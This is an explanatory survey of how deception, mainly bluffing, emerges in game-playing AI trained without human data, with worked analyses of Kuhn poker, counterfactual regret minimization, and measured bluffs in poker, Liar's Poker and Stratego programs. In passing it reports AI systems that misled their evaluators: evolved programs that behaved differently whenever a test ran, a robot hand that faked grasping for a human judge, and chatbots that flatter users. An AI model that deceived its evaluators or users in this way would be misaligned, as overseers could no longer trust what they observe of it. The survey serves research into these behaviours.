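# Deception that emerges without human examples in self-play, evolutionary and multi-agent systems

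## What counts as deception, and what counts as learning without human examples

Deception by artificial intelligence (AI) is behavior that leads a person or another system to act on a false picture of the situation. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than a dozen systems that learned to do this, including poker programs that bet heavily on poor cards and chatbots that agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The chatbots learned from enormous collections of human writing, while some of the game programs started with only the rules.

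A common explanation for deception in AI systems is that they learn it by imitating people, whose lies are in the training data. In a CNN interview that Park and colleagues quote, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because "it would have learned that from us". If imitation is the only cause, training a system without human data should remove the deception.

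A rival explanation is that deception is simply a good move in some situations, so anything that searches hard enough for good moves will find it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, gives this explanation for bluffing and cheating, and extends it to reward-maximizing systems that use no machine learning. Both explanations could be true of different systems, or of the same one. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists both imitation of data and badly specified rewards as sources of the incentive to deceive. The informative cases are therefore systems that had a reward to pursue and no human behavior to copy. Identifying them requires defining deception for a program that may have no beliefs or intentions, and "no human behavior" for a program that people built.

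### Four ways to train a system

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded human behavior. Park and colleagues mention a program that learned the party game Werewolf from logs of games between people. In Werewolf, disguised killers try to talk the other players out of voting against them. Predicting the next word of human text is imitation learning on a vast scale, and language models learn human errors this way too. For example, they repeat the folk belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis because people write it down.

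In reinforcement learning, the system has no examples to copy. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more of it. The result is a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that maps what the system observes to what it does. The designers choose the reward, but training moves the policy toward whatever earns reward, which may not be what they intended. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, cite a boat that went round in circles because a flawed reward function rewarded circling.

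In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a program learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind's DeepNash learned this way to play Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of forty pieces from the other. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as learning "from scratch", meaning that DeepNash started from random behavior, with the rules and a reward but no human demonstrations.

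Artificial evolution scores many variants of a program, keeps the best, then mutates and recombines them to make the next generation. Park and colleagues relay a case in which experimenters used a test to weed out programs that copied themselves too fast. The surviving programs looked like slow copiers whenever the test ran.

### What makes a bluff deceptive

Biologists encountered deception without evident intent long before AI researchers did. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* flash the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. We can recognize this as deception without assuming that the female plans it.

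*The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) gives the definition that much of the AI literature has borrowed. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is not the case. In a false alarm call, Y is the call and X is the presence of a predator. The other animals flee, and the caller gets the food they leave behind. The benefit condition excludes honest mistakes, such as a bird calling at a falling branch, which misleads the flock but gains the caller nothing. This definition describes *functional* deception. *Intentional* deception also requires that the signaler mean to give the receiver a false belief.

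Kenton and colleagues apply the functional definition to AI by treating "benefit" as higher reward or lower loss (the error score that training reduces). This version is arguably easier to apply than the original, because designers write the reward themselves, while biologists have to infer fitness. Park and colleagues also leave literal beliefs and goals out of their definition. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does the same, on the grounds that researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

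The same hand of poker can count as deception under one definition and not under another. Suppose a player with weak cards makes a large bet, and the opponent folds a hand that would have won. This is clearly deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition, because the bet is Y, a strong hand is X, folding is the right response to a strong hand, and the bettor takes the pot.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms has a version that does without meanings and works with probabilities only. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote it in full. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of affairs or raises the probability of a false one, and it is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and gains by it at the receiver's expense. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write out the underlying measure: the information that a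 message *m* carries about a state *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂ ( P(q | m) / P(q) ).

Suppose, for illustration, that the player holds strong and weak hands equally often, and bets big with every strong hand and one weak hand in three. Three out of four big bets then come from strong hands. An opponent who knows this lowers the probability that the hand is weak from 1/2 to 1/4 after seeing a big bet. If the hand is weak, the bet carried log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit about the truth, so it misled the opponent. To decide who gained and who lost, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what it would have been had the receiver known the true state. An opponent who knew the hand was weak would have called and won, so the fold helped the bettor and hurt the opponent. The bluff is therefore deception, but the same bet made with a strong hand under the same policy is not.

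In this example the opponent knows exactly how often the player bluffs, and the bluff misleads anyway. Fallis and Lewis accept that deception should be possible at the poker table even when the other side knows it is going on, and that a bet need not convince anyone so long as it creates enough doubt to produce a fold. The example also fits what biologists expect of signals in general. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, hold that at evolutionary equilibrium signals are reliable enough on average that receivers do better to respond than to ignore them. Big bets that are honest three times in four can meet that condition, depending on the stakes, and the bluffs depend on the honest bets to work.

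Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's definition is too broad, and their counterexample is a half-truth. An animal that is equally likely to be any of three types truthfully signals "I am one of these two". The receiver's probability for the true type rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but so does its probability for the other type named in the signal, and on Skyrms's wording that is enough to make the signal misleading. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the bluff, which lowers the receiver's probability for the truth.

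Skyrms himself raises a deeper difficulty. If a signal means whatever usually goes along with it, then a big bet means "strong hand, or bluff", and no bet is ever false. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, answer that a signal gets its content from the settings in which sender and receiver want the same thing. "Wolf" means wolf because of the honest cries, however often the boy in the story shouts it falsely. This works for alarm calls and fireflies, but it is unclear whether it works for two-player poker, where one player's gain is always the other's loss and there are no shared-interest settings to take the content from. Skyrms and Barrett concede that their proposal doesn't determine what a signal means where its conditions fail. So a bluff can mislead, in the sense of moving probabilities the wrong way, without being a false statement. Chen and colleagues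 describe a "semantic" view on which deception has to involve a false proposition. On that view the bluff is not deception, but falsely saying "I have two aces" would be.

Intentional deception is the hardest to apply. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tries to make it testable by defining belief and intention through behavior. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if a different policy would serve it just as well when that outcome is guaranteed anyway. If the opponent were certain to fold, the frozen poker network would still bet big on weak hands, but the training run that produced it would probably have produced a different policy. So whether the program intends the fold seems to depend on whether training counts as part of the agent, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

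DeepNash's bluffs count as deception in the functional sense, but whether they are intentional deception remains open. Perolat and colleagues do not claim to settle the question. They use "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, as words a human observer might choose. Their method builds no explicit model of what the opponent believes. The network may still have learned something that serves the same purpose, but nothing in the training requires it, and good play alone cannot show that it has.

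For trained systems, the workable sense of deception is functional: behavior that leads another party to act on a false picture, and that training or selection strengthened because it has this effect. This causal condition takes the place of intention in human deception. Fallis and Lewis make the same point about benefit, which matters because it provides a mechanism that reinforces the misleading signal, so the receiver's mistake is no accident. Artiga and Paternotte would drop the benefit and keep only the function of misinforming. This sometimes fits programs better, since a frozen policy can keep making a bluff that no longer benefits it.

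The history of a behavior is often hard to see from outside, so Chen and colleagues offer three observable signs that a false signal is more than an error: it becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaler increases, it recurs and strengthens in similar situations, and intervening on it changes what the receiver does. They also allow the receiver to be an evaluation procedure instead of a person, which matters for programs that mislead their own tests. However, one condition in their formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the *signaler's* belief, a notion they meant to leave out. To apply this condition to a poker program, one has to read the program's "belief" as the cards it holds.

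Concealment means withholding or removing information without sending a false signal, as poker players do when they keep their cards face down. Searcy and Nowicki leave withheld signals out of their definition of deception, since rivals in a fight or a courtship owe each other no information. They have doubts about including them even among cooperating animals, because an animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat breaks no convention by keeping quiet about small finds. Kenton and colleagues include withholding in their definition for AI, because people want AI systems to cooperate with them and a cooperative partner who keeps quiet can do damage. Both positions make sense for the relationships they address. Hiding information is only concealment among competing programs, but it can be deception when a system is supposed to report to its user.

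Signals also differ from cues. A cue gives information by accident, as human sweat does to a mosquito, while a signal exists because of its effect on others. A creature that learns to suppress a cue is concealing information, and one that produces the cue when what it normally indicates is absent has started to send false signals.

### Where people come in

No system is free of human influence, so "without human data" needs to be more exact. There are four places where people can enter.

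1. *The rules and the reward.* People always choose these. Someone decided that the program would play poker, where bluffing pays, and that chips would be the score.
2. *Recorded human behavior.* This is the channel that the imitation explanation depends on: game logs, transcripts, text.
3. *Human judges during training.* A person who scores the system's attempts shows it nothing to copy, but the person's blind spots determine which tricks earn a reward. The best-known example is a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it seemed to be holding it.
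4. *Human opponents at test time.* Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed five professionals. Games like these show that a bluff works on people. They teach the program nothing unless it goes on learning from them.

The later sections apply the same four questions to each case. Copying is a possible explanation only if the system trained on recorded behavior. Park and colleagues list AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, alongside Pluribus because it learned to feint, sending troops toward one place to distract from an attack on another. But Perolat and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's training included data from expert play. Its feints may have come from the reward, the experts, or both, and we can't tell which from the finished program.

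DeepNash had no such data, but it did have help that none of the four headings quite covers. Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion and co-author of the paper, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team used what he found to improve the program. This is very different from giving it games to copy, but a human expert's idea of good play still had some influence on which version the team ended up with.

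## Why bluffing pays in games with hidden cards

People can solve a small enough poker game by hand, without training a system, and the solution includes bluffs even though it comes from the rules alone. Such games are the simplest place to see why an optimizer with no human examples would learn to bluff. They are hidden-information games, in which each player knows something the opponent doesn't, in this case a card.

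Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, trace the mathematical study of two-player poker to Émile Borel and John von Neumann. Von Neumann's version appeared in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which gives two motives for bluffing: a player may want to seem strong when weak, or weak when strong (quoted in Guazzini and Vilone, 2009, *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games*). Seeming strong wins pots with bad hands because the opponent folds. Seeming weak earns more from good hands because the opponent puts more money in against them. The motives support each other because an observant opponent would fold to almost every bet from a player who bet only on good hands, and those hands would earn very little. A few bets on bad hands give the opponent a reason to call.

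In the book's model, as Norman summarizes it in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, the first player bets with high and low hands and checks (declines to bet) with middling ones. The player bluffs with the worst hands instead of the middling ones because a middling hand wins some showdowns without a bet, while the worst hand can win only if the opponent folds.

### Kuhn's three-card poker

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* analyzes a version of poker small enough that he could find every optimal strategy. The deck has three cards, now usually called Jack, Queen and King. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and draws a card, and nobody sees the third. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets one chip, and the first player folds or calls if there is a bet. If neither player folds, the higher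 card wins. A player wins or loses two chips if someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

Most decisions are easy. Nobody should fold a King or call with a Jack, and betting with a Queen is pointless because a King will call and a Jack will fold. The second player's hard decision is what to do with a Jack after the first player checks. Checking loses one chip for certain, but betting might make a Queen fold.

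Let *b* be the probability that the second player bets in this spot, and suppose that the first player holds the Queen. The second player is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King, and always bets the King. A bet therefore comes from a Jack with probability b/(1+b) and from a King with probability 1/(1+b). Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, so on average

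value of calling = (2b − 2)/(1 + b),  value of folding = −1.

The two are equal when 2b − 2 = −1 − b, which gives b = 1/3.

One third is the only bluffing rate at which neither player can gain by changing strategy. If the second player bluffs less often, the first player should fold every Queen, and the second player then gains by bluffing with every Jack. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player should call with every Queen, and every bluff loses two chips instead of one. A set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own is called a Nash equilibrium. A strategy that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as the second player's does here, is called a mixed strategy.

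In the earlier example of a deceptive bet, the player uses this strategy by betting every strong hand and one weak hand in three. Knowing exactly how often the player bluffs doesn't help the opponent win the chips back.

The second player will also mix bets and checks with the Jack only if both are worth the same. If the first player calls a bluff with probability *c*, the bluff is worth (1 − c) − 2c, which equals the −1 from checking when c = 2/3. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* generalizes both results. With *k* chips in the pot, a bet of one chip, and a probability *P* that the bettor appears to have the better hand, the bluffing rate is (1/(1+k)) · (P/(1−P)) and the calling rate is k/(1+k). When k = 2 and P = 1/2, these rates are 1/3 and 2/3, as in Kuhn's game.

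The table below shows the full equilibrium. The first player can choose any α from 0 to 1/3.

| Decision | With a Jack | With a Queen | With a King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens: probability of betting | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player has checked and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player, after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player, after a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

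The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, which Kuhn attributes to having to act first. Kuhn calls betting with the lowest card bluffing and passing with the highest card underbidding, and these match von Neumann and Morgenstern's two motives quite well. At α = 0 the first player never bluffs and passes with every King, while at α = 1/3 the first player bets every King and bluffs with a third of the Jacks. Any value in between involves both bluffing and underbidding. The second player's only equilibrium strategy includes bluffing.

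### What never bluffing costs

The second player's profit depends on that bluff, as the six possible deals show. Suppose the first player bets every King, checks every other card, and folds to any bet after checking. The second player follows the equilibrium strategy, but without the bluffs in one column of the table.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Play | First player's result, no bluffs | First player's result, bluffs at 1/3 |
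|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | Check, bet, fold | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Check, then a check or a bluff | +1 | +1/3 |
| Queen | King | Check, bet, fold | −1 | −1 |
| King | Jack | Bet, fold | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | Bet, called one time in three | +4/3 | +4/3 |
| Average over the six deals | | | +1/18 | −1/18 |

Only the Queen-against-Jack deal differs, and it turns the second player's gain of 1/18 into a loss of 1/18.

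An honest second player can be beaten however often they call with the Queen. If the calling rate is *c*, the first player's plan above earns an average of c/6 chips per hand. Another plan, betting every Jack as well as every King, earns (1 − 2c)/6. For any value of *c*, at least one of these is 1/18 or more. The best that a second player who never bluffs can guarantee is therefore an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand, whereas the equilibrium strategy guarantees an average gain of 1/18 against any opponent, which is a ninth of a chip better.

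Whether a good player bluffs depends on the stakes as well as the hidden card, so whoever sets the stakes decides this, perhaps without noticing. Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante. As the bet grows from one to two antes, the second player's bluffing rate rises from 1/3 toward 1/2. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, however, there is an equilibrium in which neither player ever bluffs, and the game is worth zero. The first player now checks every King, so half of the second player's bluffs would meet one. Even if every Queen folds, a bluff at twice the ante wins one chip half the time and loses three the other half. That is an average loss of one chip, the same as checking, and with a larger bet the bluff loses more.

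### How a program finds the bluff

Kuhn found his equilibrium by reasoning about the whole game, but a program with no built-in concept of bluffing can find it by playing against itself. The standard method is based on regret, the difference between what an action would have earned and what the player actually earned.

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who throws rock against paper loses one dollar. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 1 for paper, 2 for scissors and 0 for rock. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. The next throw is therefore paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Writing R(a) for the total regret of action *a* so far, and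 R⁺(a) for the same number with negative values set to zero, the rule is

probability of a = R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺ over all actions),

with equal probabilities when no regret is positive.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) applies this rule separately at every information set. An information set is everything that a player can know at a decision, namely the player's own card and the betting so far. Kuhn's game has twelve. Since the player can't see the opponent's card, the algorithm has to weigh the possible deals. For an information set I and an action *a*, it computes

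v(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a),

r(I, a) = v(I, a) − Σ_a′ σ(a′) · v(I, a′).

The sum runs over the deals *h* that fit what the player knows. In it, u(h, a) is the average payoff from taking action *a* there, and σ is the player's current strategy. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game to that point. The regret is called "counterfactual" because this weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to get there. The algorithm adds each r(I, a) to a running total and applies regret matching to the totals.

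At the start all regrets are zero, so both sides play at random. When the second player holds a Jack and the first player checks, the first player may have a Queen or a King. Each case has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, because there are six deals and a random player checks half the time. If the second player bets, the payoff averages −0.5, because the random opponent folds half the time (+1) and calls half the time (−2). Checking gives −1, and the current random strategy gives −0.75. The regret for betting is therefore 2 × 1/12 × 0.25 = 1/24, and the regret for checking is −1/24. Since only betting has positive regret, the program will always bluff with a Jack in this position on the next pass.

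The bluff thus appears after a single update, which averages a few payoffs against a random opponent that sometimes folds. The update uses no representation of the opponent's beliefs.

The same pass changes the first player's strategy too. A random opponent bets Jacks and Kings equally often, so calling with a Queen breaks even while folding loses one chip, and from the second pass on the first player calls with every Queen. If both players update together after each pass through the six deals, the first player bets every card on the second pass, so the second player never faces a check and its regrets for the Jack don't change. On the third pass, the first player checks a quarter of the Queens and a quarter of the Kings, and calls the bluff with both. Betting the Jack now loses the second player two chips, while checking loses one. This brings the regrets for both actions to 1/24, so on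 the fourth pass the second player bluffs with the Jack half the time.

The average bluffing rate over these four passes is 3/4, still much too high. While the second player bluffs too often, the first player does better by calling with the Queen, and those calls add to the second player's regret for having bluffed, which pushes the rate down. When bluffs become rare, the first player's regret shifts toward folding, and bluffing becomes profitable again.

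The process converges because of a theorem about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) states that if neither player's average regret exceeds ε in such a game, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. CFR drives average regret toward zero, and the second player has only one equilibrium strategy, so its average bluffing rate must approach 1/3. The theorem covers only the average strategies. Neller and Lanctot warn that people often misunderstand this, and that the strategy on the final pass need not be close to equilibrium.

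*CFR and Poker*, a programming tutorial, ran the algorithm on Kuhn's game for 5,000 iterations. In the average strategy, the second player bluffed with 34.3% of Jacks and called with 33.6% of Queens, and the first player lost 0.0576 of a chip per hand, against a theoretical 0.0556. The first player bluffed with 21.5% of Jacks and bet 66.8% of Kings, about three times as often, as Kuhn's family of solutions requires. The tutorial compares the first player's bluffing rate with 1/3, as though that were the only equilibrium rate, which makes the run look unfinished. In simulations in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the average strategy keeps drifting among the solutions in Kuhn's family.

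The learner has to weight deals by how likely they are given the betting. The survey also describes an implementation that treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, whatever the betting had revealed, when it worked out the best reply. It stalled before reaching equilibrium, because a learner that ignores what a bet reveals about the cards can't work out what its own bets are worth.

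Larger games have too many deals to process on every pass, so programs sample them, and a single sample can produce a misleading update. In a worked example from *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014), the first player is dealt a King and the second a Queen. The first player bets and the second folds. The update then gives folding a regret of −1 and calling a regret of +1, even though calling would have lost more. These errors average out over many samples.

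Other kinds of search reach similar strategies. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) applied CFR and a genetic algorithm (a form of artificial evolution) to von Neumann's poker. This game has many equilibria, and CFR reached one more or less at random. The genetic algorithm came close to an "admissible" equilibrium, which roughly means that no other strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

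None of these programs trained on hands played by people. Of the four ways people can influence a system, only the rules and the reward apply here. Much larger poker programs, including Pluribus, use variants of the same algorithm.

### A learner that bluffs for a weaker reason

Guazzini and Vilone tested whether bluffing would also emerge from a much simpler learning method than CFR. In their first model, four agents each put in a chip and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. They take turns to fold, call or raise, starting with equal probabilities for all three. The probability of an action then rises or falls with the number of chips it won or lost, at a rate the paper calls the learning factor. After 2,000 hands, the agents raised more often with high hands, as expected. Their strategies also departed from a smooth pattern in places, which Guazzini and Vilone interpreted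 as bluffing. These irregularities recurred in repeated simulations, but they are weak evidence of bluffing.

In their second, simpler model, two players each put in a coin and draw a card from a deck of 25, then simultaneously decide whether to call or fold. If both call, each adds a coin and the higher card takes the pot. If only one calls, that player takes the two coins. A winning call moves the probability of calling with that card from P to P + μ(1 − P), where μ is the learning factor. A losing call moves it to μP, and folding changes nothing. After 10,000 hands, the agents still sometimes called with the lowest card in the deck. The agent with the larger learning factor called more with bad cards and won money from the other. Guazzini and Vilone conclude that bluffing "emerges necessarily as rational strategy" in this game.

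The payoffs in this game don't make bluffing necessary. With the lowest card, calling wins one coin if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls. Folding loses one coin if the opponent calls and nothing otherwise. Calling is therefore better only against an opponent who calls less than half the time. If both players call with the better half of their cards and fold the rest, neither can gain by changing strategy, and nobody bluffs. The agents in the simulation bluffed because their update rule rewards any winning call, however small the gain, and never compares calling with folding. The agent that bluffed more did well because its opponent folded too often.

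It is also unclear whether these calls are bluffs. The players act simultaneously, so a call can't make the opponent fold or mislead the opponent about the caller's card before they act. In Kuhn's game, by contrast, the first player sees the second player's bet before deciding. Kuhn's game is therefore much better evidence that optimization alone produces deception.

### Why chess and Go are different

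In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a move's value depends only on the position it leads to. The opponent can evaluate that position without considering why the other player chose it. In principle, one can work backward from finished games and mark each position as a win, loss or draw with best play. Every position has a move at least as good as any other, and a player can always choose it, and even announce it beforehand, without losing anything. A move that only looks strong doesn't fool an opponent who calculates correctly.

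In Kuhn's game, this method fails when the first player holds the Queen and faces a bet. Whether the first player should call depends on how often the second player bets with a Jack, even when the second player has the King. The value of one situation depends on what the second player would have done in the other, so neither can be solved alone. The second player profits by keeping the two situations hard to tell apart.

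Chance alone does not give players a reason to bluff. Backgammon players roll dice, but both see the result, so neither has anything to bluff about. A randomized strategy is not always a bluff either. Rock-paper-scissors players need to be unpredictable, but they throw at the same time, so neither can use a throw to mislead the other.

The difference also affects which learning methods work. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that a program that keeps switching to the best reply to its current opponent will reach equilibrium in finite two-player games of perfect information where one side's gain is the other's loss, but generally won't when information is hidden. They tested this on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, using DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns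 to choose the single action with the highest estimated value in each situation. Opponents could exploit the resulting strategy heavily, and even its average over training didn't approach equilibrium.

Heinrich and Silver's program trained one network to find good replies and a second to reproduce the average of its own past replies. The program approached equilibrium from scratch, using imitation learning only on its own play.

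Jacob Bronowski recalled von Neumann telling him during the Second World War that chess is a form of computation rather than a game, and that real games consist of bluffing. The words are presumably not verbatim, according to Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes*.

People bluff at chess by setting a trap and hoping that the opponent will miss the refutation. *Bluffing In Chess*, an article on chess.com, generally advises against this, but allows it when a player is already losing and has little to lose. Perfect play would remove these bluffs because they rely on the opponent's mistakes, whereas the bluff in Kuhn's game works against an opponent who makes none.

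## Bluffing measured in poker, Liar's Poker and Stratego programs

Kuhn could calculate the right bluffing rate for his three-card game by hand, but nobody can do that for full-size poker or Stratego. Researchers instead train a program and see how it plays, and most report only how often it wins. Winning against strong opponents is indirect evidence of bluffing, since a player who never bluffs in these games reveals too much about its hidden cards or pieces. Direct evidence requires a record of the hidden card or piece, the action, and the opponent's response, preferably over many games.

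### Poker programs that beat professionals

Between 2017 and 2019, three programs reached expert level or better at no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and may bet any number of their chips. DeepStack, which Matej Moravčík and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2017, played one opponent at a time. Začiragić (2025), in *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em*, explains that it combined CFR, the regret-based algorithm, with neural networks. The networks estimated what later situations were worth, so DeepStack could recalculate its strategy during a hand without calculating through to the end of it. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player game, and their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at the six-player game.

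Besides CFR, Pluribus used abstraction, which makes a game smaller by treating similar situations as the same. According to Začiragić, Pluribus used no human data or strategies. People supplied the rules and the reward, and professionals took part only as opponents, so Pluribus can't have copied its bluffs from recorded games.

The six-player result is weaker evidence about bluffing several people at once than it seems, because most players fold early and a large share of hands come down to two players after the first round of betting (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Reasoning*). Studies of hold'em programs have concentrated on win rates and on how much a perfect opponent could win from the programs. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) set out to measure the bluffs themselves in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*.

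### Counting bluffs in Leduc hold'em

Leduc hold'em usually has six cards, but Začiragić and colleagues used a full 52-card deck. Each player receives one private card and bets. The dealer then turns up a shared card, and the players bet again. A private card that matches the shared card in rank makes a pair, which beats any hand without one. Otherwise the higher card wins, and suits break ties. Raises are fixed at two chips in the first round and four in the second.

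Two agents with very different learning methods played 100,000 training games against each other. One used CFR, and the other used DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value. Before each game, the CFR agent made ten passes through the game tree, treating the DQN agent's current strategy as fixed. After each game, the DQN agent updated its network. Neither agent had human games to copy or a built-in concept of bluffing. The trained agents then played another 100,000 games, and the researchers logged every action.

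They used two bluff detectors. The threshold detector counts any raise with an unpaired card below a ten as an attempted bluff. The statistical detector starts from a formal definition, on which a player holding hand *h* attempts to bluff with action *a* if

s(h) < E[ s(h′) | a ]  and  u(h, a) > u(h, passive).

Here s is the strength of a hand, u is the expected payoff, and the expectation is over the hands *h′* that an observer would expect the player to hold, given the action. The passive action is a check or a call. The action suggests a stronger hand than the player holds and has a higher expected payoff than the passive action. These conditions are close to the functional definition of deception, although they don't require the opponent to lose by being misled.

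Calculating an observer's full beliefs would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used the logged hands instead. A raise with a pair met the first condition if the pair was more than half a standard deviation weaker than the average pair played with the same action in the same situation. They treated unpaired hands the same way, except that every unpaired raise met the condition in situations where more than 70% of raises came from pairs.

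Both detectors showed that both agents bluffed and that the CFR agent bluffed more often. The two agents' bluffs succeeded at similar rates, with success defined as the opponent folding immediately.

| Agent that bluffed | Success rate, threshold detector | Success rate, statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | 36% | 37% |
| DQN | 34% | 39% |

Before the shared card appeared, both agents mostly called these raises. Afterward they mostly folded.

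Začiragić and colleagues conclude that bluffing comes from the game more than from the algorithm. The experiment supports this in one important respect, since two very different learners both came to raise with weak cards, learning only from the rules and the chips they won or lost. How often they bluff is much less certain.

The threshold detector counts some sensible raises as bluffs. Before the shared card appears, a nine beats a randomly dealt card about 58% of the time, and an eight about half the time, so a player who raises with a nine may expect to win. Under this detector, the CFR agent's "bluffs" were most common with sevens, eights and nines, where this mistake is most likely. Under the statistical detector, they peaked at five to seven. The DQN agent's "bluffs" peaked at four and five under the threshold detector and at five and six under the statistical one. In von Neumann's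 model of poker, by contrast, players bluff with their very worst hands.

The statistical detector has a different weakness. It uses payoffs instead of expected values, so luck can make a poor raise pass the test or a sound one fail it.

Neither agent had settled on a strategy, either. Začiragić and colleagues say that their training budget was too small to guarantee equilibrium play, and the win rates were still fluctuating. More training might not have been enough, because the proof that CFR approaches equilibrium in two-player poker requires both players to minimize regret, which DQN doesn't do. The CFR agent was learning to beat one particular opponent, so its bluffing rate may reflect how often that opponent folded. The similar success rates are also weak evidence about bluffing in general, because each agent's rate measures how readily the other folded, and the two had adapted to each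 other throughout training.

The researchers suggest that CFR bluffs more because it must stay unpredictable, whereas DQN bluffs only when it estimates that a bluff will be profitable. Their explanation may be right about the outcome, but CFR doesn't optimize for unpredictability. Like DQN, it responds to payoffs, shifting toward a bluff when bluffing would have earned more.

### Rebids in Liar's Poker

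Liar's Poker is a bidding game that Wall Street traders played with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player sees only their own digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The next player either challenges or makes a higher bid. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can accept the challenge or make one higher bid, called a rebid. If the final bid is right, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent, and otherwise pays one unit to each.

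Solly, a program by Dewey and colleagues, learned small versions of Liar's Poker by playing billions of hands against itself, with no human hands to imitate. Its network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The researchers adapted the training algorithm DeepMind had developed for Stratego. Solly's human opponents were seven people who had played for high stakes in the 1980s and 1990s.

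| Game | Hands played | Hands Solly won | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits each from 1 to 3 | 100 | 48% | −$4 (standard error $10) |
| Two players, five digits each from 1 to 5 | 100 | 55% | +$10 (standard error $10) |
| Solly and two people, three digits each from 1 to 3 | 100 | 54% | +$17 (standard error $15) |

Dewey and colleagues call Solly the first AI to defeat elite players at this reduced game, but these results support only the claim that it plays about as well as those players. None of the three results differs clearly from zero, and the researchers' test of the three-player game gave a P value of 0.27.

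The researchers' best evidence that Solly bluffs at Liar's Poker is how often it rebids. In the three-player game, it rebid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each person. Experienced players had long thought that rebidding so often was a mistake, so Solly would have been unlikely to pick up the habit from human games even if it had had access to them.

A rebid is not always a bluff, however. A player with several 3s might misleadingly open with 2s, wait for the challenge, and then bid truthfully on 3s. A player with a weak hand might instead rebid on a digit that the others feel less comfortable challenging, to escape a losing bid. Telling these cases apart would require matching each bid to the digits the bidder held.

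The results for weak hands are also hard to interpret. In the three-player game, Solly won 62% of the time with the weakest type of hand, one of each digit, while people won 50%. In the two-player game, Solly won 34% of the time with such hands and people won 40%. A hand with one of each digit comes up in 6 of 27 deals, so these percentages are based on roughly 22 hands per player.

Dewey and colleagues found that self-play often rewards unreasonably high bids, because the opponent bids higher still and loses. They regard this as an obstacle to training Solly on larger versions of the game, since a better opponent would challenge the bid. But the bid earns a reward only because of its effect on the other player, which makes it a simple example of reinforcement for misleading someone.

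The opponent improves too, which limits such exaggeration. To measure how easily another player could exploit Solly, the researchers froze versions of it at different stages and trained new programs to beat them. After 10,000 training steps, Solly lost about one unit per round to these programs. Later versions lost about a quarter of a unit. The most a bidder can win is two units. The researchers only approximated the best opponent, so a stronger one could win more from Solly.

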